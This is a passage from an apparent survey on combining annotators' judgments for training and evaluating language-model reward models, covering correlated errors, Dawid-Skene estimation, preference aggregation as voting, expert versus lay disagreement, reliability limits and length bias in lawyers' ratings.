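Here n is the number of annotators and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. If ρ is 0.2, ten annotators are worth about 3.6 independent ones, and however many are added, they are never worth more than five independent ones.

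Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to judgments of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each pair of sentences had labels from 100 people. Ten of these labels, drawn at random, were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. Nine language models given the same pairs were worth only 2.2 to 2.5 votes. On the hardest dataset, the models' majority was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have reached about 94%. People's errors therefore seem to overlap less than models' errors. However, Kohli took the majority of the 100 people as the correct answer, so any mistake most people made counted as correct, and the vote counts for humans are probably too high.

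The effective number of votes mainly affects how certain a developer can be of a result. If ten judges each compare two systems on 100 prompts, their 1,000 votes provide less evidence than 1,000 independent votes would when the judges' errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this with ten machine judges, made by giving each of five language models two different sets of judging instructions. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.21. In one set of simulated comparisons, counting every vote separately produced a statistically significant winner 79% of the time, compared with 52% when each prompt was counted once. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number does not predict how often the majority will be right. When a few judges tend to make the same mistakes, the average correlation can fall while majority decisions get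 worse.

Better judges are not necessarily more independent. Three leading models from different companies were right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. This may be because they get the same few difficult pairs wrong, though Hossain and colleagues found that adjusting for difficulty, as measured by weaker models, made almost no difference.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

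A plain majority vote also counts every annotator equally, however competent they are. Suppose a food scientist is right about 95% of pairs and four other annotators are right about 60%. If they err independently, the majority of the five is right 80% of the time, which is worse than asking the scientist alone. The best rule for independent annotators weights each vote by ln(p/(1−p)), where p is that annotator's accuracy. The scientist's vote gets a weight of 2.9 and the others get 0.4 each, so the scientist outvotes all four together.

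To use these weights, a developer has to know who is accurate, which normally takes an answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to do without one. They were working on patient records, where the true answer to a question is often unavailable. Their method gives each annotator a table of error rates, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls a confusion matrix. For each possible true answer, the table contains the probability that the annotator will give each possible label. It can therefore represent someone who catches every dangerous reply but also flags many safe ones. The method usually runs as follows:

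1. Guess the correct answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each annotator's error rates by comparing their labels with the guesses.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate how probable each answer is for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose the current estimates are that one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others 60%. The first chooses answer A and the others choose B. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the probability that A is correct is

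(0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.144 / 0.180 = 0.80

The method gives more weight to the minority's answer. In the next round, this pair counts as four-fifths of a correct answer for the first annotator and one-fifth for each of the others. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), the method does better than majority voting when annotators' error patterns differ.

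The estimates of reliability come entirely from how annotators agree with one another, which is why *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls the method "a popularity contest for labels". This works if annotators err independently, because then accurate annotators tend to agree with each other and inaccurate ones disagree with everyone. It fails when errors are correlated. Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time, while two others always choose the answer with more bullet points, which is right 60% of the time. The two always agree, so the method estimates their accuracy at 100%. The better annotator agrees with them on 58% of pairs, so the method estimates that annotator's accuracy at 58%. The combined answers are right 60% of the time, but the method reports them as certain. A majority vote would give the same answers but wouldn't report them as certain.

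An even simpler failure occurs when everyone shares the bias. With two possible answers, the same labels could come from people who are right 70% of the time or, if every correct answer were reversed, from people who are right 30% of the time. The labels alone can't distinguish these cases. Because the method starts from the majority vote, its result is the case in which most people are usually right.

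In Kohli's experiment, Dawid–Skene scored 70.7% on the hardest dataset, slightly below the 72.0% of a simple majority vote, and did slightly better than the majority vote on another dataset. Weighting the models by their measured accuracy hardly helped either. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) reports better results with a method that models which judges tend to vote together. It outperformed older methods on three real tasks with language models as judges. The paper also gives a case with three annotators in which a method that assumes independence is nearly certain of the wrong answer, even though it has the correct error rates for each person. But the new method can correct a mistaken consensus only if the votes differ in pattern from those of a correct one. Five people who share a false belief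 about rice may vote exactly like five people who are right. A developer then needs some items with trusted answers, which Hossain and colleagues also recommend.

Dawid–Skene also requires several people to label the same items, and users who choose between two replies to their own questions don't overlap in this way. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest having a stronger and a weaker model write the two replies. If careful users choose the stronger model μ of the time, a user with attentiveness η, between 0 and 1, chooses it with probability

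1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Someone who picks the stronger model only half the time over many questions is probably clicking at random. A rate of 60% is ambiguous. It could come from a fully attentive user who prefers the stronger model 60% of the time (μ = 0.6), or from a careless user (η = 0.2) who would always choose it when paying attention (μ = 1). Cai and Li propose resolving this by having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen pairs. But the simplest version of the formula assumes that all careful users would choose the stronger model equally often. A careful user who likes the weaker model's brevity, and so picks it half the time, gets the same rate as someone clicking at random, and the developer will discard their choices.

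### Fifty-three readers and 300 essays

Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, wanted to know why people disagree when they grade student writing. For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) gave 300 papers by first-year college students to 53 distinguished readers, including English teachers, scientists, lawyers, editors and business executives. The readers sorted the papers into nine grades without common criteria, because the aim was to see what opinions people hold when nobody tries to align them.

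Of the 300 papers, 94% received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and no paper received fewer than five different grades. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31. More than half of the variation in grades was random or peculiar to one reader. The rest included substantial agreement about which papers were good and differences among five "schools of thought" about grading.

Averaging would have produced very stable grades despite this disagreement. If 0.31 is the typical correlation between two readers, a standard formula predicts that the averages from two panels of five would correlate at 0.69, and those from two panels of 53 at 0.96. A second large panel of similar people would therefore rank the papers almost identically. But this ranking would depend on how many readers of each school were on the panels, and a different mix would produce an equally stable but somewhat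 different average.

The readers' standards were hard to predict from their professions. Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another, so a developer who averaged the lawyers' scores separately from the scientists' would not have separated the schools of thought.

### Three psychiatrists with one rubric

Clear criteria and similar training should reduce such differences. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested this in mental health. They wrote prompts in which an invented user describes symptoms of depression, psychosis, addiction and other conditions, and collected 360 responses from four language models. Three certified psychiatrists rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and potential harm. The psychiatrists had spent 90 minutes practising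 and discussing their differences before they began, and they used detailed written descriptions of each score.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in the ratings that reflects differences between the responses. Agreement on the eight factors ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and by convention anything below 0.40 is poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the figures to between 0.223 and 0.556, still below the 0.60 that counts as good. On average, the psychiatrists disagreed more about responses concerning suicide than about those concerning attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

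In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different approach. Expert A asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply could drive them away. Expert C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot usually can't know. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from incompatible but legitimate clinical philosophies, and that an average of the ratings represents none of them.

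Their clearest evidence comes from the factor the experts agreed on least, whether a response was open about the limits of a chatbot. Expert C gave a high score only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if it suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy. C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, while A's average was 3.8. A score of 3, between the two, would match neither expert's standard.

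The other factors offer weaker support. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so we cannot tell how much of the disagreement was random. People are also unreliable at reporting what influenced their judgements, as Chen and colleagues found with chatbot users. And the measure of agreement is lower when one rater is stricter than another, even if both rank the responses identically. Pairwise comparison would remove that effect, but it would not help with the ratings of openness, because an annotator who gives nearly everything a 2 has no preference between most pairs.

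Even that dispute is partly easy to resolve, because anyone can check whether a response says it comes from an AI. The psychiatrists disagree about whether it has to say so. That is a policy question, and adding more psychiatrists could not answer it by measurement.

### One reward for people with different aims

Developers usually train one reward model on everybody's choices, so the training has to combine different standards into a single score. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not in the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. They prove that, given unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often, the fitted Bradley–Terry scores rank outputs by their Borda count, a voting rule. Here, an output's Borda count is the share of people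 who prefer it to another output, averaged over all the other outputs.

Suppose a user asks for comments on their first short story, and the model can give a frank, balanced or flattering reply. Sixty percent of annotators rank the replies in that order. The other 40% think new writers need encouragement, so they rank balanced first, flattering second and frank last.

| Reply | Preferred to frank | Preferred to balanced | Preferred to flattering | Borda count |
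|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Balanced | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Flattering | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model will rank the balanced reply first, although most annotators prefer the frank one to either alternative. That may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks the balanced reply last. But the balanced reply comes first only because the data includes the flattering reply, which almost nobody would want the model to send. Without that reply, the frank one wins by 60% to 40%. In the lease example, the same averaging put the second-best answer first because of uneven attention. A developer could not tell from the choices alone whether uneven attention or differing preferences produced the ranking.

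Annotators who understand this can exploit it. If just over a third of those who favour frankness pretend to like the balanced reply least, its Borda count falls below 60% and the frank reply wins. People with a stake in how a chatbot discusses politics or a company's products might do this, though paid annotators may have little reason to.

The Borda count also leaves out how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college and learns from their feedback. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for students from low-income families. If the information is a small nuisance to 80% of users, with a value of −1, and is worth +20 to the other 20%, including it has an average value of 3.2. But 80% of users will vote against it, so the chatbot will learn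 to leave it out. They prove that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value. Ratings could recover it if a 20 from one person meant the same as a 20 from another. They add that giving more influence to people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

Hidden context can also come from the developer. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, but the reward model wasn't told which was which. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgements scored the harmful reply higher for 4% of these prompts, and one trained only on helpfulness did so for 52%. A model trained on both sets of judgements, which conflicted on these prompts, did so for 25%.

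*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every method of learning from preferences implies a rule for collective decisions. A developer who trains one reward model on many people's choices has adopted such a rule, whether or not anyone discussed it.

### One oracle, several, or a distribution

These results bear on whether there should be a single oracle score. The best argument for one is that many questions have the same answer for everyone. A user's belief in reheating does not make the rice any safer, and a single standard lets a developer say that annotators who chose answer B were wrong, even if they were the majority. It also makes the best use of scarce data, since every judgement helps estimate the same function. But a single score serves people poorly when their needs differ from the average, as the low-income students' do, and it works poorly on questions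 where the average is a position that nobody holds.

Another option is a separate oracle for each user or group. Much of the disagreement Hume considered blameless would then stop being a problem, because a writer who wants frankness and one who wants encouragement could each get the reply they prefer. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) supports this option with an economic model in which companies compete for users and can tailor their chatbots to each one. In the model, the companies may end up serving every user as well as a fully aligned model would, even if no company shares any user's aims. This result depends on a condition about how the companies' aims relate to the users', so it doesn't establish that competition has this effect in practice.

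Separate oracles are hard to estimate because each person supplies very little data. The usual solution, described in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), is to learn a few common reward functions from everyone and estimate each user's mix of them from a handful of choices. Methods listed in *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) gather more data by questioning users directly. Training a whole language model for every user is expensive, so *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) suggests cheaper alternatives, such as generating several replies with one shared model and using the user's own reward model to choose among them. Grouping people would supply more data per oracle, but people in the same profession may not share standards, as the essay readers and the psychiatrists show.

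A more serious problem is that a personal oracle learned from a user's choices can reproduce mistakes made out of ignorance as if they were preferences. Someone who keeps choosing answers like B will get a reward model that favours bad advice about food. To avoid this, the developer has to decide which choices express preferences and which are mistakes, using a standard that doesn't come from the user's choices.

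The remaining option is to give each output a distribution of scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* proposes reward models that estimate how widely an output's score varies with the hidden context. The strongest argument for this is that it distinguishes a reply that everyone finds mediocre from one that half the annotators love and the other half consider dangerous. A developer can then be cautious about the second reply. When Siththaranjan and colleagues judged each reply by the bottom 1% of its distribution, one version of their reward model scored the harmful reply higher for 13% of the jailbreaks, compared with 25% for the ordinary model. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness on harmless prompts fell only from 68% to 66%. The improvement on jailbreaks came from the caution, because the same model scored the harmful reply higher for 32% of them when each reply was judged by its average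 score.

Distributions are harder to learn than single scores because different distributions can predict the same choices. If two replies have average scores 1 point apart and each reply's scores have a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts that 76% of people will choose the better one. It also predicts 76% if the averages are 2 points apart and the standard deviations are 2. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) therefore adds coarse labels of each reply's quality to the comparisons. A distribution also doesn't show why people disagree, so a split caused by ignorance can look the same as one caused by values.

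However the ratings are distributed, the chatbot still has to give a response. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes models that present every reasonable answer and models that give each answer as often as a chosen population would. Presenting every view works for a contested political question, but less well for someone in crisis who needs a short reply. On the rice question, matching the population would sometimes mean recommending the rice. Judging a response by its lowest ratings lets whoever objects most veto it. For the psychiatrists' ratings of openness, this would amount to adopting expert C's rule that the chatbot must always remind the user that it is an AI.

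## How the gap is measured without an oracle

However a developer combines annotators' scores, the result may differ from the oracle score. To estimate by how much, researchers compare annotators with a reference judgement that they have more reason to trust than one hurried choice. It may come from other annotators who agree with each other, from a checkable answer, or from experts with plenty of time. Researchers can also deliberately make one of two texts worse, so that they know in advance which is better.

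None of these references is neutral. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how lawyers judge legal documents, observes that each method of assessing quality itself defines quality, so it can't also be the standard for choosing between rival definitions.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Agreement between annotators is the easiest evidence to collect, because it needs no answer key, but it only loosely limits how accurate they can be. Suppose one answer in every pair is truly better, and two annotators agree on 72.6% of pairs, as the annotators who trained InstructGPT did. On the other 27.4%, exactly one of them is right, which adds 13.7 percentage points to their average accuracy. That average is therefore between 13.7%, if they are always wrong when they agree, and 86.3%, if they are always right when they agree. The agreement rate rules out an average accuracy of 95%,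 but it doesn't show that the annotators are right more often than wrong.

Detailed instructions usually raise agreement, which helps only if the instructions are right. A developer can also raise agreement by dismissing annotators who disagree with the majority. In the reheated rice example, that could mean dismissing the only person who had heard of the toxin.

### How noise limits a correlation

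Researchers often report how closely a scorer, such as a reward model, correlates with annotators' ratings. If the ratings are noisy, a correlation of 0.6 may be close to the best possible. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) shows how to calculate this limit, using a method that goes back to work by Charles Spearman in 1904.

Let Y be the human score for a text, usually an average over a few raters. It is the sum of a stable part T and a random error e that has nothing to do with T. The reliability of the scores is the share of their variance that comes from the stable part:

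ρ = var(T) / var(Y)

A perfect scorer would output T exactly. Its correlation with the human scores is the covariance of T and Y divided by both standard deviations. Because the error is unrelated to T, the covariance is just var(T), and the fraction reduces to sd(T)/sd(Y), which is √ρ. An imperfect scorer loses correlation in the same proportion:

observed correlation = correlation with T × √ρ

If the human scores have a reliability of 0.6, even a perfect scorer correlates with them at only √0.6, or about 0.77. A scorer that correlates with the true scores, T, at 0.8 will correlate with the human scores at about 0.62.

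A reliability of 0.6 is fairly typical, but some ratings are much less reliable. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports 0.49 to 0.55 for one person's ratings of how well models interpreted passages of text. The three psychiatrists' averages had reliabilities between 0.223 and 0.556, so a perfect scorer's correlation with them could reach only 0.47 to 0.75. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compares machine judges with workers' ratings, the averages for 237 occupations had a reliability of about 0.09. That implies a maximum correlation of about 0.30, although the paper states that this figure depends on its assumptions and is not a universal limit. Averaging more people's ratings improves reliability considerably. In *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of how models represent meaning, one person's ratings had a reliability of 0.25 to 0.40, and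 averaging eight people's ratings raised this to 0.72 to 0.84.

Uto shows that a scorer can do better than the agreement between two people, which researchers often treat as the upper limit. Suppose the average of two raters has a reliability of 0.6. By a standard formula, each rater alone has a reliability of about 0.43, which is also the correlation between them. A third, equally noisy rater would correlate with their average at √(0.43 × 0.6), or about 0.51. A scorer that reaches 0.55 therefore exceeds both human figures but is still well below the true scores, which would correlate with the average at √0.6, or about 0.77. With the noisiest simulated raters in Uto's tests, two raters agreed with each other at 0.48, on a measure where 1 is perfect, while the true scores agreed with the raters' average at 0.80.

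The difference can be even larger with many raters. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) used fluency scores from 80 raters of spoken English. Their average was so reliable that a perfect scorer could reach 0.99, but a single trained rater reached 0.62.

None of these figures involves R\*. In Uto's derivation, T is the average score that a population of such raters would give, so it includes any mistakes they share. If they all overrate long essays, a scorer that matches T perfectly overrates them too. The formula still limits how closely the raters' scores can correlate with R\*, because their random error is unrelated to R\* as well. Scores with a reliability of 0.6 can't have a correlation with R\* above 0.77. If the average rater's opinion correlates with R\* at 0.8, the scores will correlate with it at 0.62. Averaging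 scores from more raters can raise that correlation to at most 0.8.

### Checkable answers

To detect mistakes that annotators share, researchers need a reference that doesn't depend on the annotators' opinions. The simplest is a pair of answers, one correct and one incorrect. Wen and colleagues' programming tests provide such a reference, as do the summaries in which Stiennon and colleagues swapped people's roles. Researchers in mathematics education have compared judges' rankings of students' work with the students' exam marks.

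A check covers only part of quality, and a person who reliably spots a wrong sum may still be a poor judge of a business plan. For many professional texts, the available facts also don't show how good the writing is. A researcher could ask lawyers which of two court briefs came from the winning side, but *JudgmentBench* rejects this test because good briefs lose when the facts are bad or the judge is unsympathetic. Lawyers might do well on it because they recognise strong cases, and an excellent judge of briefs might do badly.

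Another option is to test whether a text does its job. *Is human scoring the best criteria for summary evaluation?* (2020) points out that ordinary readers use a summary to learn what a document says and have no interest in scoring it. The paper therefore favours measuring how much a summary helps a language model fill in words hidden from the original document.

One of its experiments also casts doubt on human scores as a target. When the researchers compared each summary with only the few sentences it helped most with, instead of the whole document, their measure matched experts' scores more closely. They suspect that the experts had done something similar, reading the summary and then checking only the most promising part of the document. If so, a scorer can come closer to human ratings by copying this shortcut. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not observe how the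 experts read. Usefulness is also an incomplete standard, because a summary crammed with names may help fill in missing words and still be unpleasant to read.

### Professionals and crowd workers in 2021

For most open-ended text, researchers treat a careful expert's judgment as the reference. Two studies from 2021 showed how far crowd workers' judgments could differ from it. Neither study used models like today's, but both give some indication of why experts and crowd workers disagreed.

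In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) re-examined the results of a 2020 news translation competition. Professional translators marked every error in the output of ten "systems" per language pair, some of which were human translators. The penalty was 5 points for a serious error, 1 for most small ones, and 25 for a hopelessly garbled passage. Crowd workers and a separate group of professionals also rated the same translations from 0 to 6. The table shows where each human translation ranked.

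| Human translation | Original competition | Crowd workers, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English to German, second | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| English to German, paraphrased | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Chinese to English, first | not ranked | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese to English, second | 9 (last) | 7 | 2 | 2 |

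Both groups of professionals rated every human translation above every machine translation. The crowd workers did not, although they used the same scale as one of those groups, so the scale can't be the whole explanation. The crowd workers' average ratings for German also varied less between systems, from 4.85 to 5.31, compared with 3.32 to 5.16 for the professionals. Researchers and translators had judged the German translations in the original competition, so it was not purely a test of crowd workers.

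The crowd workers were probably wrong here, rather than just wanting a different kind of translation, because most of the serious errors were mistranslations. In the original competition, the people who judged translations from Chinese had compared them with another English translation, so they couldn't check them against the Chinese. The paraphrased German translation is less clear. Its translators had deliberately avoided the obvious wording, and Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers marked it down because literal translations are easier to check. A language student might have good reason to prefer a literal translation, but newspaper readers usually don't.

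Professionals are a better reference for whole systems than for single sentences. The two groups of professionals ranked the systems almost identically, but their rankings of individual passages matched only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

In the other study, *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (2021), crowd workers and English teachers rated short stories from 1 to 5. Reddit users wrote some of the stories, and GPT-2, an early language model, wrote the others. Some crowd workers saw one story at a time, and others saw a human story and a GPT-2 story for the same prompt together. The researchers repeated the ratings of human stories on three days, so the first column contains ranges.

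| Advantage of human stories | Crowd workers, one story at a time | Crowd workers, both stories together | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.10 to 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 0.02 to 0.27 | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| Likability | −0.05 to 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

One way to test whether lay readers are mistaken is to give them information they lacked and see if their judgement changes. When crowd workers saw both stories, their ratings moved most of the way towards the teachers' ratings, which suggests that the other workers missed the difference because they had nothing to compare the story with. Many had also barely read the story, since on average about 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically took less than 40 seconds to read a story and rate it on four qualities.

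The rest of the gap could come from differences in skill, care or taste. On likability, the teachers agreed with each other no more than chance would predict, so there was hardly a shared standard for crowd workers to violate.

### Experts on business decisions

Experts also disagree when the task is realistic and they have hours to spend on it. For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) recruited 47 people with experience in finance, marketing, business or product management. These recruits wrote 413 questions based on European cases they had worked on, and each question came with a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should do. Two experts then judged the answers of six models, including Claude Fable 5, without knowing which model had written which. They scored each answer on five general qualities, went through the checklist and ranked all six. This took about five hours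 per question.

The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ was 0.34 between the two experts' rankings, which means the experts ordered about 67% of pairs the same way. It was 0.43 for rankings based on the checklists, or about 72% of pairs. Breaking a judgement into specific points seems to have made it depend a little less on the judge.

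Each expert's own ranking, scores and checklist agreed much better, with τ between 0.67 and 0.77. A halo effect could produce the same agreement, so this doesn't prove that each expert had a stable standard. A better test would be to have the same expert judge the same answers again a month later.

The experts were much more consistent about which models were best. The ten harshest and ten most lenient evaluators ranked the models in nearly the same order, and the researchers estimate that 150 questions would have been enough to establish the ranking. As with translation, expert judgement is a good standard for comparing models over hundreds of texts, but it is unreliable for deciding whether an annotator got a single pair wrong.

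The question writers also answered 33 of the questions, and other experts judged these answers blind alongside the models' answers. The human answers ranked first 74% of the time. They counted as solving the task 92% of the time, compared with 57% for the best model on the full set of questions.

This comparison favours the humans in two ways. Whoever wrote a checklist knew exactly what the answer should contain. Question writers also had to rewrite any question on which a smaller model met more than 60% of the checklist, so the questions tended to be hard for models. The first problem affects the rankings less, since the experts could prefer a model's answer regardless of the checklist. No lay readers took part, so the study can't show whether an ordinary manager would have chosen differently or regretted the choice.

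### Expert and lay readers of fiction

The idea that lay readers simply want something else is most plausible for fiction. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes and several language models imitate 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. The writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then compared human and AI excerpts, though the writers never judged their own.

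Some of the AI excerpts came from models given only a detailed prompt with samples of the author's work, and the rest came from models the researchers had trained further on the author's complete works. The table gives the share of comparisons in which readers chose the AI excerpt. The figures for prompted models were calculated from the study's odds ratios.

| | Expert readers | General readers |
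|---|---|---|
| Prompted models: better written | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted models: closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Further-trained models: better written | 58% | 70% |
| Further-trained models: closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

When the models had only a prompt, experts and general readers disagreed about which excerpts were better written. A developer who took the experts as the standard would conclude that general readers were usually wrong, while one who chose general readers would train the model to write in a way that experts dislike.

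The general readers' preference was too consistent across the group to be chance, but it was weak. Two general readers agreed on roughly 55% of these pairs, and two experts on roughly 77%. Chakrabarty and colleagues expected low agreement because tastes in fiction vary. Careless reading would also lower agreement, although readers had to justify each choice in two or three sentences.

Experts and general readers both judged style with a passage by the real author in front of them. When the models were prompted without further training, general readers split almost evenly between the human and model imitations, whereas experts clearly favoured the human ones and mostly agreed with each other. General readers were probably missing something, since the question was about resemblance and not enjoyment. They could still perceive style, because they chose the further-trained models' imitations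 80% of the time.

The case for trusting general readers on quality is that fiction is written for people like them, and nobody can check whether an excerpt is well written. The case for trusting the experts is close to Hume's remark that florid writing soon becomes tiresome. Experts were less likely to choose an excerpt the more it resembled typical AI writing, partly because of its clichés, while general readers didn't mind. If general readers came to agree with the experts after reading fifty such excerpts, their first choices would look like inexperience, but if they still enjoyed the clichés, the difference would be one of taste. The study didn't test this, but the answer matters for a chatbot because the same people use it every day.

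The experts aren't neutral either, because they wrote the human excerpts, and people with the same training may like the same kind of prose. Loyalty can't fully explain their judgments, though, since they preferred the further-trained models' writing to that of their colleagues. The two groups also agreed about which writing was better on those excerpts, so a developer would not have to choose between their preferences.

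In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) argue more generally that such disagreements reflect different priorities. They combined five collections of stories with judgements from 101 readers. For each reader, they trained a small model that used 17 measurable features to predict which of two stories the reader would prefer. The readers fell into two groups. One included most lay readers and gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary, while the other included most experts and gave more weight to themes, rhythm and changes in emotional tone.

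However, the lay readers and the experts had judged different stories. In one collection, business students compared film synopses by a small language model with those of average writers, and preferred the model's 58% of the time. In another, experts compared models' stories with stories from *The New Yorker*, and preferred the models' 2% of the time. A feature can only influence a reader's choices if it varies between the stories being compared, so the two groups' preferences may differ partly because they read different stories. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this problem by showing both groups the same excerpts.

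### Texts made to differ in quality

Researchers can avoid asking anyone which text is better by producing texts whose order of quality they already know. One method is to have an expert improve a draft. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used 1,282 paragraphs written by language models and then edited by professional writers, and assumed that every edited version was better than its draft. Both versions respond to the same instruction and say much the same thing, so they differ mainly in what the editor chose to fix.

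An editor can make a paragraph worse, or merely different, so the assumption that edits improve the text needs support. The researchers trained reward models on pairs of original and edited paragraphs, and nine experienced writers then judged new texts. The writers agreed with the best reward model 66% of the time, and 72% of the time when its scores clearly differed. The edits therefore reflect standards that other professionals partly share, though this doesn't show that lay readers share them.

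The paper also combined five collections into a benchmark of 4,729 judgements of writing quality. Experts supplied four of the collections, but 41% of the judgements are public votes. If experts and the public want different things from writing, no scorer can match both sets of judgements perfectly.

In *JudgmentBench*, the researchers instead told a model how good its answers should be. They took 30 tasks from a collection by the legal AI company Harvey, such as making a clause more favourable to a client or drafting counterarguments to a brief. Claude Opus 4.6 answered each task 50 times at each of three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", so that one unusually good or bad draft would not decide the result. Its instructions set the same level for six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance.

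Fifty-one practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience judged the answers. From one task to the next, each lawyer alternated between comparing the three answers in pairs and scoring all three with a rubric that legal experts had written for that task. This produced 1,530 comparisons and 1,539 rubric scores.

| | Pairwise comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judgements that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
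| Average rank correlation with the intended order after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

For rubrics, a judgement matches if the answer from the higher level gets the higher score, and a tie counts as half a match. Guessing would give 50%. By this standard, comparisons were more accurate than rubric scoring. They also took well under half the time, which supports the old argument that comparing is easier than scoring.

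The rank correlation looks much better than the 66.9% because it is calculated after combining all the lawyers' judgements on a task. With about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels, the majority would be right about 93% of the time if each comparison were right 66.9% of the time and the errors were independent. The pooled comparisons actually put 83% to 97% of the tasks in the intended order, depending on the pair of levels. Two lawyers judging the same pair of levels favoured the same one only 55% of the time, so annotators who hardly agree can still produce an accurate ranking when there are enough of them. The two lawyers usually saw different versions of the answers, which would have lowered their agreement.

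Pooling helped the rubrics little. The combined scores ranked answers from any two levels in the intended order on only 53% to 60% of tasks. On about three-quarters of the individual criteria, answers from different levels earned the same number of points. The rubrics mostly gave credit for including particular content, and an "intermediate" answer often included as much of it as an "excellent" one.

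### Whether the intended order deserves to be the standard

These results show that the lawyers' comparisons matched the researchers' instructions to a language model. The comparisons also matched quality only if those instructions produced better legal work.

Some evidence suggests that the created differences in quality were real. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience reviewed several ways of creating them and judged that the method used resembled the variation in junior lawyers' work. Lawyers who took longer than the median time matched the intended order 71% of the time, compared with 65% for faster ones. More attention should help annotators find a real difference, although slower lawyers may also differ in other ways.

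The strongest evidence against the intended order is how closely it follows length. In 99.3% of the pairs, the answer from the higher level was also longer, and a typical "excellent" answer was twice as long as an "intermediate" one. Someone who always chose the longer answer without reading either would have matched the intended order far better than any group of lawyers did.

The researchers investigated this by asking 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. They kept each "excellent" answer and had the model rewrite the weaker one so that it was longer than the excellent one by about as much as it had been shorter. The lawyers had originally chosen the excellent answer 70.3% of the time, and now they chose it 43.7% of the time. To separate length from everything else, the researchers assumed that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it:

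70.3% = 50% + Q + L
43.7% = 50% + Q − L

Here L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of all other differences. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L = 13.3 points, which leaves Q = 7.0 points. Length therefore accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%. If the answers had been the same length, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent one about 57% of the time.

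The calculation assumes that the rewriting changed only the length, so the 66% measures bias only if the extra words were padding. A longer legal answer may instead cover more exceptions and so be more useful, in which case the lawyers were right to like some of the new versions and the intended order misplaced them. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 94%.

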